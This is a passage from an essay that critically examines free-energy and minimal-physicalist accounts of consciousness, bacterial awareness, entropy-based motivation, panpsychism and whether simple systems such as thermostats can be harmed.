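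For this reason they reject neutral monism, the view that the basic stuff of the world is neither mental nor physical. They think it would imply that every system with a blanket really represents its surroundings, and that even single cells have minds. They prefer reductive materialism, the view that physical properties explain mental ones, but admit that they can't conclusively rule out the alternatives. Their objection to neutral monism won't persuade someone who already believes that cells have minds.

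### Which systems are conscious?

Friston and colleagues link unconscious inference to shallow models, such as those that describe reflexes and thermostats, and conscious inference to deep models, which compare several possible futures and select an action. They draw no sharp line between the two because they think "conscious" is a vague term, like "bald". They still think the right structure and functions are enough for consciousness, just as a heap of sand consists only of sand even though "heap" is vague.

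They use this to explain why many people can imagine an exact physical copy of a person that has no experiences. Perhaps those people are really imagining a copy with some small part missing. That may be true of some, but philosophers who use the example usually insist that nothing is missing.

A bigger difficulty is that depth measures planning, and experience may not require planning. A newborn in pain is probably not comparing possible futures, while a drone that chooses between routes around a storm is. Friston and colleagues would also ask whether it helps to describe the system as representing things, but it helps to describe the drone that way too.

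They compare their account with integrated information theory, which starts from five features that its supporters find in every experience. They find a counterpart in the free energy principle for each feature. For unity, the counterpart is that each internal state encodes a single belief. But the air in the room also encodes a single belief, so these counterparts can't be what makes a system conscious. Ramstead and colleagues concluded that the free energy principle can't, even in theory, distinguish conscious systems from others. If so, the idea that consciousness needs a deep model is a separate hypothesis, and the evidence for it has to come from studying creatures we already know to be conscious.

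### What a bacterium could be aware of

Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2021), in *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness*, start with the simplest organisms instead of people. They define consciousness as the capacity to have experiences, however basic. They ask what a given system is aware of and how this affects what it does. They don't try to answer the "hard problem" of why physical processes come with experience at all, which they regard as a set of intuitions to overcome.

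Their theory treats every physical interaction as an exchange of information. If two systems together have a finite number of distinguishable states and are not entangled, meaning that each has a state of its own, then everything that passes between them amounts to a finite list of answers to yes-or-no questions. Each system in turn writes its answers on their shared boundary, and the other reads them. The boundary is a Markov blanket because information can pass between the systems only through it.

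An answer is useful to a system only if the system can compare it with a standard, which quantum theory requires to be a physical thing. Fields and colleagues call this standard a quantum reference frame and argue that a system can be aware of something only if it has a reference frame for that thing. In *E. coli*, the balance between two forms of a protein determines whether the bacterium swims straight or tumbles, and the usual balance serves as the standard.

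This view predicts that *E. coli* can't experience three dimensions, even though it moves through them, because it has a reference frame only for the line along its own body. Swarms of another bacterium, *Myxococcus xanthus*, kill and eat other microbes. The view predicts that they can't connect the killing with the meal, because they seem to detect prey and food by separate systems that don't communicate. Microbes may live in a continuous present that consists mainly of taste and stress.

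These are good reasons not to credit a bacterium with more than its machinery allows. But they only limit what it could be aware of if it were aware of anything. Having a standard for smoke doesn't make a smoke alarm aware of smoke. Fields and colleagues say that they derive their results from the assumption that consciousness involves information exchange, but that assumption allows information exchange without consciousness. To argue that bacteria have experiences, they return to the continuity argument, citing the mechanisms that bacteria share with us and the lack of any obvious biological break.

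In *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?*, Fields, Albarracin and colleagues (2025) suggest that a system experiences whatever is on its boundary. They acknowledge that this is "highly deflationary", because it makes "experience" another word for a physical trace. In that sense a beach experiences a footprint, so we need another word for what a person loses under anaesthetic.

### Entropy as a motive

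In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, the philosopher Alex Kiefer (2025) compares three theories of why agents explore and learn when nobody rewards them. He argues that in all three, agents maximise entropy within certain limits. Entropy here measures how varied the possibilities are. An agent that always does the same thing has an action entropy of zero, and one that is equally likely to do any of four things has an entropy of 1.39 nats.

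The most radical of the three is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent's only goal is to keep its future actions and situations as varied as possible. Suppose the agent can always choose between two actions, which is worth 0.69 nats a step, and each step counts for 10 per cent less than the one before. Staying alive forever is then worth 6.9 nats, and death is worth nothing because a dead agent has no choices. So the agent avoids danger without being told to value survival.

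Kiefer objects that death has zero entropy only in simplified models. A real body decays and its molecules disperse, which raises their entropy, so an agent that wanted only entropy ought to find death attractive. It avoids death only because the model has already separated the agent from its environment. Kiefer therefore thinks motivation is a general push towards variety, which the agent's boundary and needs limit. He calls this the "will to live", a term he borrows from Schopenhauer.

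In *Entropic motivation and the roots of agency*, a talk he gave to Levin, Kiefer argues that goals alone don't explain everything animals do. For example, a cat that isn't hungry still plays with its prey. He considers the objection that motivation requires a target, because to be motivated is to want something one lacks. He replies by defining motivation as movement that comes from within. But that definition also covers a clockwork mouse, which is moved by its own spring and doesn't want to go anywhere.

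The more serious problem is that Kiefer's argument about death uses two kinds of entropy. The agent in the model favors varied actions, and a corpse takes no actions, however widely its molecules disperse. The two quantities also differ greatly in size. Warming a gram of water by one degree adds about 10²¹ nats of physical entropy but gives an agent no more actions to choose from. *Information and Efficiency in the Nervous System* explains more generally that thermodynamic entropy concerns a system's own microscopic state, not what the system represents.

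Kiefer needs a link between thermodynamic and variational free energy, and he had already proposed one in *Psychophysical identity and free energy* (2020), which considers the possibility that a system's thermodynamic free energy directly encodes its variational free energy. For a brain, this would require groups of neurons to represent probabilities through partly random activity. This specific claim about brains could turn out to be true, but it gives us no reason to think that a dispersing gas is motivated.

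In the talk, Kiefer also argues that today's language models have sophisticated cognition but primitive motivation. In living things, he says, small random fluctuations combine into the flexible behaviour of the whole organism, while a digital computer forces each part to be exactly 0 or 1. Levin replies that even very simple deterministic programs can be hard to predict, including by the programs themselves.

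### Is this panpsychism?

Friston and colleagues reject panpsychism because it makes mind a basic feature of everything, which adds irreducible mental properties to the physical ones. Minimal physicalism adds no such properties, but it applies to molecules as well as to people, and some readers take it for panpsychism. *Toward an Ontology for Third Generation Systems Thinking* (2023) describes it as panpsychism and calls a molecule a "proto-agent" that somehow perceives its surroundings. Kiefer says his own view is consistent with panpsychism, which he is increasingly happy to defend.

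A variational principle might help panpsychists with their hardest question, the combination problem. If each of my cells has a small mind, how do they make up my single one? Fields and colleagues think this question makes no sense in their theory, because two systems always have different surroundings and so their reference frames can't combine. That doesn't explain how my experience relates to whatever my cells experience. Markov blankets could at least suggest where one mind ends and another begins, but they suggest too many boundaries, since a cell, a person and the whole biosphere might each have a blanket.

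No variational principle can provide evidence that mind is everywhere. If two worlds had exactly the same motions, but pebbles felt something in one and nothing in the other, both would obey the same equations. Some panpsychists accept this and argue that physics describes only what matter does, so experience may be what matter is like in itself. The free energy principle also describes only what things do, so it doesn't make their argument any stronger.

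### What would harm a thermostat?

Whether simple systems have minds matters partly because it affects how we should treat them. Biologists can now grow small clusters of human brain cells and build living things that never evolved. Levin objects that ethical debate about such constructs focuses on how closely they resemble a human brain. He thinks neither a creature's appearance nor its origin will be a good guide to whether it deserves protection, and that calling it a "machine" or a "robot" will not settle the question. He suggests we may need a broader ethic, like the Buddhist concern for all sentient beings, to treat agents well when they have preferences and concerns but unfamiliar bodies.

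That advice is sensible for things that might have preferences and concerns, but pursuing a goal in the thin sense is no evidence of either. A thermostat in a freezing shed, set to 40 degrees with a heater that can never reach it, will fail at its goal all winter. If failing at a goal were a harm, a million such thermostats would add up to a great harm, and we could end it by turning down the dials. Levin himself warns against crediting thermostats with hopes and dreams.

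Free energy doesn't show that a thermostat can be harmed. If the shed's temperature is far from what the thermostat's model predicts, we could call the difference a prediction error. But Fields and colleagues point out in their 2025 paper that logic doesn't require us to link prediction errors with feeling bad.

*Mind the matter*, a paper on soft robots, proposes that a system can value things if its own existence is at risk. This fits a bacterium much better than a thermostat, since penicillin destroys many bacteria but a low setting does not destroy a thermostat. Some philosophers think this risk is enough to give every living thing interests, while others think only creatures that can feel have them. A thermostat has no interests on either view. Most of us seem to hold the second view in practice, since we take antibiotics without regret.

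Sheikhbahaee and colleagues worry that if we get used to saying that particles only act "as if" they had goals, we may come to think of the values of conscious creatures in the same way. That would be a mistake about an injured dog, for example, which actually wants the pain to stop.
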